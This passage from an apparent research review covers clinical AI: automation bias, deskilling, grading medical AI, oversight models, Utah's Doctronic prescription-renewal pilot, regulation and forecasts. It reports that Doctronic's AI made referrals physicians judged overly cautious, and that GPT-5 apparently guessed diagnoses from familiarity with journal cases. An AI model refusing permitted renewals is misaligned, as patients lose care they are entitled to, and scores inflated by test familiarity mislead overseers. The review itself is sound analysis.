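The clearest measurements of automation bias come from breast imaging. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These results show that expertise gives only partial protection, though they probably exaggerate the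 problem, because no patient depended on the ratings and in practice users would soon stop trusting an AI that was wrong so often.

An AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. In another experiment, ten British breast-screening readers working alone detected a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, but only 39% when they had its prompts. A clinician may similarly overlook a diagnosis because a chatbot's otherwise convincing list omits it. This would make omissions, the most common serious error in NOHARM, especially hard for a supervisor to catch.

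Training doesn't reliably prevent automation bias. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. The researchers randomly gave some of them LLM advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of six cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

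There is also evidence that clinicians can trust AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI beat 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but its advice did not improve their average performance because they gave it too little weight. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 37 evaluators with different levels of expertise judged case analyses by LLMs and physicians. Their opinion of the models rose with benchmark scores, but by less and less as the scores improved. If doctors' trust follows the same pattern, they may continue to reject good advice from much better models.

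However, doctors may reject good advice from an AI because they prefer their own opinion to anyone else's, not because they distrust machines. In one experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. That experiment concerned accepting bad advice, not rejecting good advice, but it suggests that the problem is partly how doctors use advice from any source. If so, a doctor who became more comfortable with AI might still be a poor judge of when it was wrong.

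Sánchez plausibly suggests that AI advice is easier to use in some tasks because it is easier to check. A radiologist can check a mark on a scan by looking at that spot, but checking a diagnosis requires much the same reasoning as making one. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading by two radiologists, and reduced the reading work by 44%. The trial shows that AI helped radiologists, but it had no AI-only group, so it can't show whether radiologists improved on the AI's results.

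Rajpurkar would divide the work between the AI and clinicians instead of having a clinician review everything. The AI would read the cases it was confident about, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they were unsure. This would keep clinicians from changing most of the AI's correct answers. But it requires the AI's confidence to be a good guide to its accuracy, and that wasn't true of AMIE in Boston or ChatGPT Health.

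### Deskilling

A clinician who relies on AI every day may become worse at working without it. Sánchez, whose search ran until August 2026, found only one study that measured this directly. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

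| Colonoscopies without AI | Number | With at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the software arrived | 648 | 22.4% |

An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer, so a doctor who finds fewer of them may leave more patients at risk. Detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for other differences. But they did not randomly assign anyone to use the software, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been falling for another reason. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill would last, and the study doesn't show whether the doctors had become less able to see adenomas or were looking less carefully.

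The result doesn't mean that the software harmed patients overall. In a separate randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of colonoscopies with similar software and 40.4% without it. A clinic that always used the software might therefore find more adenomas even if its doctors' unaided skill declined. The decline would matter when the software failed or was unavailable.

Such a loss of skill could also affect supervision, although finding adenomas is very different from checking a chatbot's reasoning. If the clinician in the simple model corrected only 30% of wrong answers instead of 40%, review would stop helping once the AI was right about 86% of the time, instead of 89%. Sánchez proposes auditing clinicians' unaided performance to detect such a decline. For diagnosis, hospitals could do this with old cases, so no patient would have to go without the AI's help.

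## Licensing, testing and monitoring clinical AI

Old cases could also be used to test an AI, but someone has to decide which of its answers are right. Most studies leave that to physicians, which works well as long as the physicians know more than the system. Suppose a panel of examiners finds the right diagnosis in 85 of 100 cases. System A always gives the same answer as the examiners, so it is also right in 85 cases. System B is right in those 85 cases and in ten more that the examiners got wrong, so it agrees with them at most 90% of the time. System A would score higher on an examination graded by agreement, although it makes three times as many mistakes as System B.

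Examiners can also overlook the same things. According to Science News, Raji and colleagues complain that tests based on physicians' knowledge leave out what nurses and other medical staff know.

### Finding a better standard

One solution is to wait for evidence that doesn't depend on the examiners' opinion. Suppose the examiners think that the woman with high calcium has an overactive parathyroid gland, while the AI blames her antacids. If her hormone level is low, and her calcium returns to normal after she stops taking them, the AI was right. But many patients, including about half of those in Google's Boston study, never have a test that confirms the diagnosis. Doctors also order decisive tests mainly for patients who worry them, so a system's accuracy on confirmed cases may not hold for everyone else.

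Patients' health is a better standard for judging treatment, because an examiner can count strokes without knowing which drug was the right choice. But this takes many patients. Even the Kenyan trial, with nearly 10,000, was too small to show whether the AI prevented treatment failures. According to the newsletter Dose of AI (2026), Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg argued in *Nature Medicine* in April 2026 that funding tends to go to building new models instead of the slower work of showing that they help patients.

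A panel of specialists can assess a clinical AI more quickly. Researchers can show the panel the patient's later records, which the AI didn't have, and specialists may recognise a right answer that they wouldn't have thought of. This lets a panel judge a system that is somewhat better than its members. It still can't give proper credit for an answer that the whole specialty wrongly rejects, and specialists are expensive and often disagree.

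Examiners can also look at how a system reached its answer. In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026) want tests of AI agents to cover clinical reasoning, the safety of each step and the use of resources, as well as the final output. A physician who cannot tell whether an AI's diagnosis of a rare disease is correct can still see that the AI ordered a dangerous test along the way.

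### PrecepTron, a trained grader

All of these methods except counting outcomes require physicians' time, which is limited. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce physicians' marking with a model called PrecepTron. They collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers by 160 clinicians and nine AI models in earlier studies. They fine-tuned an open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, separately for each marking scheme, using 2 to 46 cases. Most of the answers had earned high marks, so the team repeated the rarer low-scoring ones during training to prevent the model from doing well by marking everything high.

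The table shows how often each grader's score differed from the physicians' score by at most one point on a scale from 0 to 5, or by at most 10% of the total marks.

| Answers being marked | Physicians with each other | PrecepTron | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal* conferences | 92% | 92% | 87% | 83% | 74% |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 61% | 30% | 68% | 28% |
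| Management cases | 95% | 80% | 71% | 80% | 84% |
| Written reasoning on teaching cases | 77% | 81% | 75% | 78% | 82% |
| Emergency department cases | 88% | 91% | 87% | 86% | 91% |

PrecepTron agreed with the physicians about as closely as they agreed with each other, except on management, where its agreement was much lower. It is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, so patients' records need not leave the hospital.

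The general models' results give reason to doubt studies that use them as graders without checking their marks. When grading the same answers to the landmark cases, Gemini gave an average mark of 74%, GPT-5 59% and Claude 57%. That 17-point difference is larger than the gap between AI and physicians in several published comparisons. Buckley's team found no systematic tendency for the three models to favour their own answers, but Feng's team found a strong one in GPT-5.5.

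The definition of agreement is generous. In the emergency department study, a list counted as correct if it earned 4 or 5 points, so a grader that gave 3 where the physicians gave 4 would mark a correct list as incorrect and still count as agreeing. After correction for chance, PrecepTron's agreement on those cases was slightly lower than that of the untrained model it started from (a kappa of 0.60, compared with 0.68).

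A more basic limit is that PrecepTron learns the physicians' mistakes along with their standards. When the team used it to re-mark five well-known studies, it reproduced their main findings, which confirms that it marks much as the original physicians did but not that they were right. In one case, a 70-year-old woman had a racing heart because a hole had formed between her gullet and the sac around her heart after a procedure for an irregular heartbeat. GPT-5 saw only the opening words of the case and suggested a thyroid disorder and two common heart rhythm disturbances. PrecepTron gave it full marks. Buckley and colleagues call this a borderline judgement that may reflect lenient marking by the physicians. If physicians had undervalued a correct but unfamiliar answer, PrecepTron would probably undervalue it too.

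The grader is still useful for experiments that would take physicians too long. Buckley's team gradually revealed 50 recent *New England Journal* cases to GPT-5, whose presentations are typically about 1,080 words long. After roughly 40 words or fewer, the correct diagnosis was among GPT-5's first ten in 42% of cases, but it came first in only 12%. In one case, GPT-5 had read only that a 19-year-old woman had been admitted, and its first suggestion was the correct one, a rare autoimmune inflammation of the brain. With no symptoms to go on, it presumably relied on knowing what kind of illness in a young woman gets into the journal, which would be a very poor way to diagnose patients in a hospital. Familiarity with the test can therefore raise a model's top-10 score, and the team recommends releasing the facts gradually and giving credit when a model revises its diagnosis appropriately.

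### What a test of superhuman performance would need

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine* in July 2026, includes a table of eight comparisons of AI with physicians. The AI scored higher in all eight, by 8 to 55 percentage points on the main measures, but the comment concludes that such results "do not establish safety or effectiveness in real patient care". The table also has almost no evidence on whether AI can beat the leading specialists.

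A second table lists nine benchmarks covering skills from reading chest X-rays to placing orders in a health record. A single average across them could hide a serious weakness, such as poor handling of conflicting evidence, so a strict test should have a separate pass mark for each task and another for dangerous errors.

The number of cases needed to test a clinical AI depends on the pass mark. Showing that a system beats the best specialists, and not just Vinod Khosla's benchmark of the median physician, would take a large test. If specialists were right 85% of the time and a system 90%, and each side answered different cases, researchers would need nearly 700 cases per side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing that a system is safe would take even more. To be 95% confident that it makes a dangerous error in fewer than one case in 1,000, examiners would have to see it handle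 about 3,000 cases without one.

All these cases would have to stay secret, which would make it hard for outsiders to check the results. Buckley's team has released the five management cases used to test o1-preview, so other researchers can now examine them, but developers can also train on them.

### How closely a clinician watches

Passing a test doesn't guarantee that a system will work well in a clinic, so clinicians also have to monitor it in use. In the closest form of oversight, a clinician approves every decision before it takes effect. This can stop a wrong dose before the patient takes it, but it saves the least time. When the AI is clearly more accurate than the clinician, the clinician may also overturn more good answers than bad ones.

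Another arrangement has a chatbot interview the patient and leaves the decisions to a physician. Google tested it in 2025 with guardrailed AMIE, described in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. The chatbot may not give individual medical advice. After the interview, it writes a summary, a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient, which a primary care physician later edits and approves. In 60 scenarios with actors, guardrailed AMIE took better histories than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and physicians who worked under the same restriction, and the decisions after the physician's review were also better. Clinicians don't normally interview patients under a ban on giving advice, so the study probably understated their abilities, as Google's team acknowledges.

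A physician who reviews a chatbot's conversations after they end can work through several cases without waiting for anyone to type, and can catch a bad plan before the patient hears it. But if the chatbot failed to ask a relevant question, such as whether the patient takes antacids, the physician has to notice the gap and contact the patient again. Meanwhile, a patient with an emergency may be waiting for an answer.

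With live monitoring, a clinician watches the conversation and can stop it, as in the Boston study. This is the best safeguard if an emergency arises or the patient becomes distressed, but it is expensive, because a physician who watches one chat at a time could conduct the interview instead. One person could monitor many chats if software raised an alarm when something went wrong, but then patients' safety would depend on the software detecting the problem.

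A less laborious method is to let the AI act and audit a sample of its decisions. Sampling is good at finding common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If 5% of 1,000 prescription renewals have a problem, a random 10% sample will almost certainly include some of them. If only two of the renewals are dangerous, the sample has about a 19% chance of including at least one, and the patients may have taken the drugs before the audit.

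The last possibility is no clinical oversight, which is how most people use chatbots at home. This takes none of a clinician's time, but mistakes are discovered only if a patient, a pharmacist or another doctor notices them.

Developers do not always make clear which arrangement they mean. Google calls the plan for its AI co-clinician "triadic care". Dose of AI reports that the AI deals with patients under a physician who keeps the final judgement. The physician could approve every message or read a summary at the end of the day, and these options differ greatly in safety and cost.

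### A licence for software

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed in *JAMA* in May 2026 that autonomous clinical AI should need a licence, as doctors do. The comparison is attractive because medicine already gives new doctors independence gradually. An AI could likewise begin with a clinician approving every decision and move to audits once its record was good enough. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) similarly matches four levels of autonomy to the tests and human oversight each requires.

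A chatbot's licence would have to be narrower than a doctor's. A doctor's licence generally covers all of medicine, but training, professional norms and hospital rules keep psychiatrists from performing surgery. A chatbot that is excellent at renewing prescriptions may be poor at recognising emergencies, and it has no professional conscience to restrain it. Its licence should therefore specify the tasks, patients and perhaps drugs it covers.

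Licence renewal would also have to work differently, because a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, whereas doctors' abilities change slowly enough for a licence to last for years. A newer model isn't always better, as the PhysicianBench results for successive versions of Claude showed. It would be safer to require a new test whenever the model changed than to rely on a fixed renewal date. Regular audits would also be safer, since guidelines and patients change even when the software doesn't.

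It is less clear whom a licensing board would discipline. The threat of losing a licence makes doctors careful, but for an AI the threat would have to influence the company that provides it. Suspending a widely used system could also leave thousands of people without their usual care on the same day, whereas other doctors can usually take over a suspended doctor's patients.

### Utah's prescription renewals

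Utah has come closest to giving an AI a medical licence. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask Doctronic, a commercial chatbot, to renew existing prescriptions. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania described this as "giving something that is not human a medical license" (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. It runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to another 12. The state promises not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice against these renewals, and not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorised.

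Suppose the woman with high calcium takes hydrochlorothiazide, which is one of about 190 drugs on the approved list. A renewal would work as follows:

1. She proves her identity and photographs the bottle or its label.
2. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription network, and passes her to a doctor if it finds a newer one with a different dose or schedule.
3. The chatbot asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests.
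4. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines, then either authorises 30, 60 or 90 days' supply or refers her to a doctor.
5. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can ask a doctor to review it.

The drug is a thiazide, so a renewal could harm her. If she mentions her high calcium, the chatbot should refer her. If she doesn't, her prescription history won't reveal it, and a physician who reads the same conversation may well approve the renewal too. Access to her medical record could prevent that renewal. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require this access and compared it with the information American clinicians usually have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is fair because many of them renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient.

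The agreement divides the pilot into three phases. A physician must approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. In the third phase, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, company executives said in August that the company would check only 10% of cases in the second phase, which would be much weaker than the signed plan.

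Even the signed plan could miss a rare danger. If one patient in 500 would receive a harmful renewal, there is about a 61% chance that the first 250 patients would include no such case. The second phase matters because that chance falls to about 8% after all 1,250 patients.

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The AI referred the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and physicians thought 31% of the clinical referrals were overly cautious.

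The 91% is more informative than the 97%. A second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had not agreed, so the extra review could raise the figure but not lower it. All the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has since begun an independent review. The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they would have missed anything it failed to ask about. Yesil (2026) points out in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* that agreement measures compliance with a protocol and doesn't show that patients avoid harm from their drugs over time.

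The excessive caution is probably easier to fix. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. But unless the system also gets better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, it will approve more of both.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents about three months after the launch. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misusing the chatbot, though it cannot dispense controlled drugs. The office also had no robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about help at any hour and in several languages. The case for the pilot depends on those benefits. Doctronic's proposal notes that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary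 care doctors, and people who run out of a drug while waiting for an appointment may also come to harm.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it began, and in April it called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused, pointing out that physicians were still approving every renewal, but it has since set up a joint working group with the board. Perrone reports that the five people overseeing the pilot are AI specialists and that none is a doctor. That seems a mistake, because judging whether a renewal was safe requires medical knowledge. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

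In August the pilot was still in its first phase, with doctors approving every renewal, so its results provide little evidence of how the AI would perform alone. Yesil reports that other companies in Utah's programme are going further, with August AI handling refills for chronic disease and Nolla Health writing first prescriptions for acne. A first prescription is a bigger step than a renewal because no clinician has already decided that the patient needs the drug.

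### Device law, payment and liability

Most state laws are based on the assumption that a licensed human writes each prescription, as the law firm Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* explains. Utah can waive only its own rules, and federal law also limits prescribing to licensed professionals. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

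The FDA regulates much diagnostic software as a medical device. Since 2016 the law has exempted some software that advises health professionals, provided that they can review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on them. A chatbot that advises patients doesn't qualify. The experiment with CORA casts doubt on the exemption's assumption that clinicians can judge a recommendation well if they see the reasons for it, because CORA misled some physicians even though it quoted its sources.

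Medical device law fits general models awkwardly because these models have no single use and change often. The FDA can approve a manufacturer's planned changes in advance, which suits predictable updates such as retraining on more scans. The full effects of moving a chatbot to a new general model are much harder to predict. In 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments.

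Payment systems are also designed around human clinicians. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, pays for the services of doctors and certain other practitioners, and software doesn't qualify as a practitioner. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let an AI prescribe drugs if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved it. How companies are paid will affect safety. A company that charges for each prescription renewal earns more by approving more renewals, while one that sells appointments earns more by referring more patients to a doctor. Medicare's ACCESS programme, announced in December 2025, ties payments for technology-supported chronic care to measured results such as lower blood pressure. This rewards better health but could also encourage companies to avoid patients who are hard to treat.

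It is unclear who pays if an AI harms someone. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has brought them the question. Utah's agreement preserves patients' right to sue, and Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. That insurance may cover a claim, but a patient would still have to prove that someone was at fault.

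European Union law on cross-border care defines a prescription as one issued by a member of a regulated health profession, so a chatbot cannot prescribe in its own right. An independent body must generally assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment before it can be sold. The EU's AI Act also requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can override or stop them, and it specifically mentions automation bias. These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026.

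Europe has gone further than the United States in settling liability. A new directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Courts may presume a defect when the technology makes it too difficult to prove one. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

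## Predictions about when AI will exceed clinicians

The sooner AI will be good enough to practise medicine alone, the more urgently governments need these rules. A forecast can help them plan only if people can later agree whether it came true, so it needs to name the task, the clinicians AI has to beat, and a deadline. Forecasts about medicine usually leave at least one of these vague.

### Dated predictions

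Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, gave three versions of one prediction in November 2025. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he wrote that medical superintelligence, meaning expert-level diagnosis of every kind and capable planning in working clinics, would arrive "in the next few years". The Star's *Microsoft launches 'superintelligence' team targeting medical diagnosis to start* (2025) reports that he had a "line of sight" to it within two to three years, though it would still require breakthroughs. He was clearest in *Nature*, where, as Topol quotes him, he expected models in the next couple of years to be "better than the vast majority of expert clinicians in any discipline at diagnosis".

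That version still doesn't define "vast majority" or "expert", and the verdict could depend on either definition. For example, according to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), DAMO RADAR, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that reads abdominal CT scans, did better on average than 23 of 26 radiologists (88%) on scans from 300 patients. But the three who beat it were all among the 11 senior radiologists, so it outperformed only 73% of that group.

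Suleyman's main evidence is also weaker than he suggests. His post says that human doctors "max out at about 20%" on cases where MAI-DxO reached 85%, but Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* gives 20% as the physicians' average, and the best of them scored about twice that. These physicians were also generalists, while his prediction is about experts in every discipline.

The *JAMA* paper forecasts that autonomous AI will probably be ready for real cognitive work in "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030", according to Southwick. The forecast doesn't compare AI with clinicians, and "some" workflows could be very few. Utah's prescription renewals might be enough to fulfill it as soon as physicians stopped approving each one. Whether AI is "ready" is also a matter of opinion unless the word refers to a trial result or a regulator's decision.

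Doximity, an American professional network for doctors, published a more sceptical forecast by its chief AI researcher. In *LLMs Alone Won't Bring Us Medical Superintelligence*, Mullie (2026) argues that LLMs don't reliably learn from experience and may solve a problem once but fail on an almost identical one. They also generate facts, such as an infusion rate, that ordinary software could calculate exactly. Mullie thinks medical superintelligence will need a system that improves itself, exact software for settled facts and calculations, and physicians who judge whether each change is an improvement. Mullie rightly warns that while a chatbot's mistake may now disappear when the conversation ends, a system that learned from its own output could repeat the mistake with every later patient.

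Mullie gives no date, though, and the definition makes the claim hard to refute, because an LLM that diagnosed better than every specialist but did not improve itself would not count as superintelligent. Few people propose using an LLM alone, since MAI-DxO and many medical products already combine one with other software. Doximity also has a commercial interest in the argument, because it offers its own AI tool, Doximity Ask, and advertises that 12,000 American clinicians help improve it. Microsoft has a similar interest in Suleyman's optimism.

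Some forecasts about AI in general also imply dates for medicine. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published it in November 2026. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

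These two forecasts disagree less about diagnosis than their dates suggest. Full automation would presumably include surgery and nursing, so AI could surpass every diagnostician well before 2040 without contradicting Erdil. The phrase "virtually all tasks" also allows exceptions, and medicine could be one, because a diagnosis is much harder to check than software.

The table restates each forecast as a testable claim. It adds a 90% threshold and the requirement for a trial, which the forecasters might not accept.

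| Forecaster | What AI would have to do | Comparator | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman, as Topol quotes him | Diagnose unseen cases more accurately in every specialty | 90% of specialists, each in their own field | November 2027 |
| *JAMA* authors | Treat several common conditions without a clinician approving each decision, with results at least as good in a randomised trial | Physicians | End of 2030 |
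| Mullie | Outperform them with an LLM and no other software (Mullie predicts it won't) | The best specialists | None given |
| AI Futures Project | Outperform them at virtually all tasks | Top experts | End of 2027 (35% to 65% chance) |
| Erdil | Outperform them after an intelligence explosion | Any human expert | End of 2028 (20% chance) |

### The radiology forecast

The best-known prediction of this kind has just reached its deadline. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do a better job within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). The economist Joshua Gans recalls in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016* that nobody on stage objected. Gans distinguishes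 Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the task of reading images, which was within Hinton's expertise, from his advice to stop training radiologists, which concerned a whole job and depended on many things outside that expertise.

The prediction about the task was fairly accurate. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. American regulators have since cleared more than 700 radiology models, but most look for a single finding on one type of scan, and their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points at a new hospital. One radiologist described a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

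A much broader model arrived only at the end of Hinton's ten years. RADAR, which *Science* published in September 2026, looks for 146 conditions in 18 parts of the abdomen. According to its developers' summary, *RADAR*, it learned from more than 400,000 CT examinations and doctors' reports on them, so nobody had to mark each abnormality by hand. In nearly 40,000 real examinations its average AUC was 0.913, which means that, given one patient with a condition and one without, it would rate the first as more likely to have it about 91% of the time. Hinton was therefore right about several narrow tasks and nearly right about abdominal CT, but not about radiology as a whole.

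Hinton's advice against training radiologists turned out badly, since a doctor who started training in 2016 would have qualified during a shortage. The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade, and training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. Radiologists' average income that year was $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites a government projection that radiology employment will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

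One reason is that radiologists do more than read scans. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. That share is probably too low for a typical radiologist, because the total included teaching, hands-on procedures and meals. Demand for scans has also grown, with caseloads rising by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

These two facts could outweigh a large gain in speed. In tests, doctors read each scan 30.7% faster with RADAR's help. If reading takes 36% of a department's time, that saves roughly 11% of its total work. If the caseload then grows by 25% and all the department's work grows in proportion, the department needs roughly 11% more radiologists than before, even with the AI.

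Faster reading of medical images can increase demand for imaging. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. Digital systems spread in the early 2000s, and imaging use among insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

Hinton has since said that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and was wrong about the timing but right about the direction, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. Gans argues that radiologists' work seemed unusually easy to automate, so people should be more confident that AI won't displace other workers now that radiologists are thriving. That is reasonable evidence about the past decade, but most of the models from that period could answer only one question about one kind of image. A system that can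 take a history, interpret a scan and choose a treatment would replace much more of a doctor's work. Radiologists' job security is also poor evidence about AI's accuracy, since a hospital may need more doctors even if AI is better at one of their tasks.

### Extrapolating from test scores

Forecasters often start from how quickly scores have risen. On the 70 *New England Journal* cases that both models attempted, GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis or a very close one in 51, and o1-preview, released 18 months later, did so in 62. The next model could not improve by another 11 on this set, because only 8 cases remain.

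Extrapolating the errors makes more sense. They fell from 19 to 8, or 58%, and another drop of that size would leave three or four. But a test this small could hardly confirm such an improvement. If a new model corrected five of the eight errors and made no new ones, chance alone would produce such a one-sided change about one time in 16. The test therefore becomes worse at measuring progress as models approach a perfect score. Microsoft's larger set of cases left more room for improvement, and o3 scored 29 points higher on it than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released less than a year earlier.

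Extrapolating also assumes that a better model could fix the remaining errors. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) casts doubt on this by comparing radiologists and a Gemini model with the majority opinion of five other radiologists. It uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a reader misses findings or reports false ones. The human readers' best score was over 0.98 when all five agreed, but 0.72 when only three did. A model that stopped improving at 0.72 on those scans might be limited by the five radiologists' disagreement rather than by its own ability.

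Trends can also stop holding when the test changes. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) used 50 difficult scans, on which radiologists were right 83% of the time, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for Google's new model. At that rate, AI would have caught up with radiologists by about February 2026.

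The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the best model nearly matched radiologists on raw accuracy in a second version of the test, with 200 cases. The best model was again Gemini 3 Pro, ahead of newer ones such as Claude Fable 5. It had trailed radiologists by 32 points on the first version, so the gap probably narrowed because the cases, the radiologists or the rules had changed, not because AI had improved. The new rules let participants answer "I don't know", which lowers the raw accuracy of anyone cautious enough to use that option.

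The second version's main score rewards that caution. Each case is worth up to ten points, and a confident wrong answer loses as many points as a confident right answer earns. A model that answered all 200 cases with full confidence and got 130 right would score 600. A model that got 110 right and 10 wrong with full confidence, and declined to answer the other 80, would score 1,000 despite making fewer correct diagnoses. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. A forecast based on accuracy alone would therefore leave out caution, which is one of the abilities an AI needs to work unsupervised.

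### When AI can do it, when a trial shows it, and when it is allowed

A forecast can refer to any of three dates: when a system becomes able to do a task, when a trial shows that patients do at least as well with it, or when regulators allow it and insurers pay for it. Suleyman's prediction is about the first. Hinton's advice made sense only if all three dates were close together.

Testing alone can take years. Google's team released its first AMIE results in January 2024, but its Boston study, which had no comparison group, appeared in *The Lancet* only nearly three years later.

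Regulators sometimes approve medical software, and insurers pay for it, before it has been proven to work. According to Works in Progress, early trials suggested that radiologists found more breast cancers when software marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The FDA approved such software in 1998, and Medicare began paying $7 extra per mammogram in 2001. By 2010 doctors used it for about 74% of American mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 found that clinics that adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancers. Medicare didn't end the extra payment until 2018.

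Payment and insurance rules often delay the use of an accurate system. In the United States, Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, so a hospital that let AI read scans alone would lose that income. Malpractice policies often cover only readings that a physician has reviewed, because insurers fear that one faulty program could harm many patients at once.

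IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is one of the few systems that can work without a doctor reading the image. Its approval covers only adults not already diagnosed with such damage, and it must reject poor photographs and refer those patients to an eye specialist. Its maker agrees to compensate clinics for the software's errors if the clinics followed the rules. A chatbot that treats many conditions would need much broader approval, and its maker would take on a much larger risk.

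Public opinion could delay the use of AI without a doctor's supervision. Emanuel told Southwick that people are "a little more forgiving of death by human than death by machine". If regulators share that attitude, they may require AI to be considerably safer than doctors before they let it work alone.

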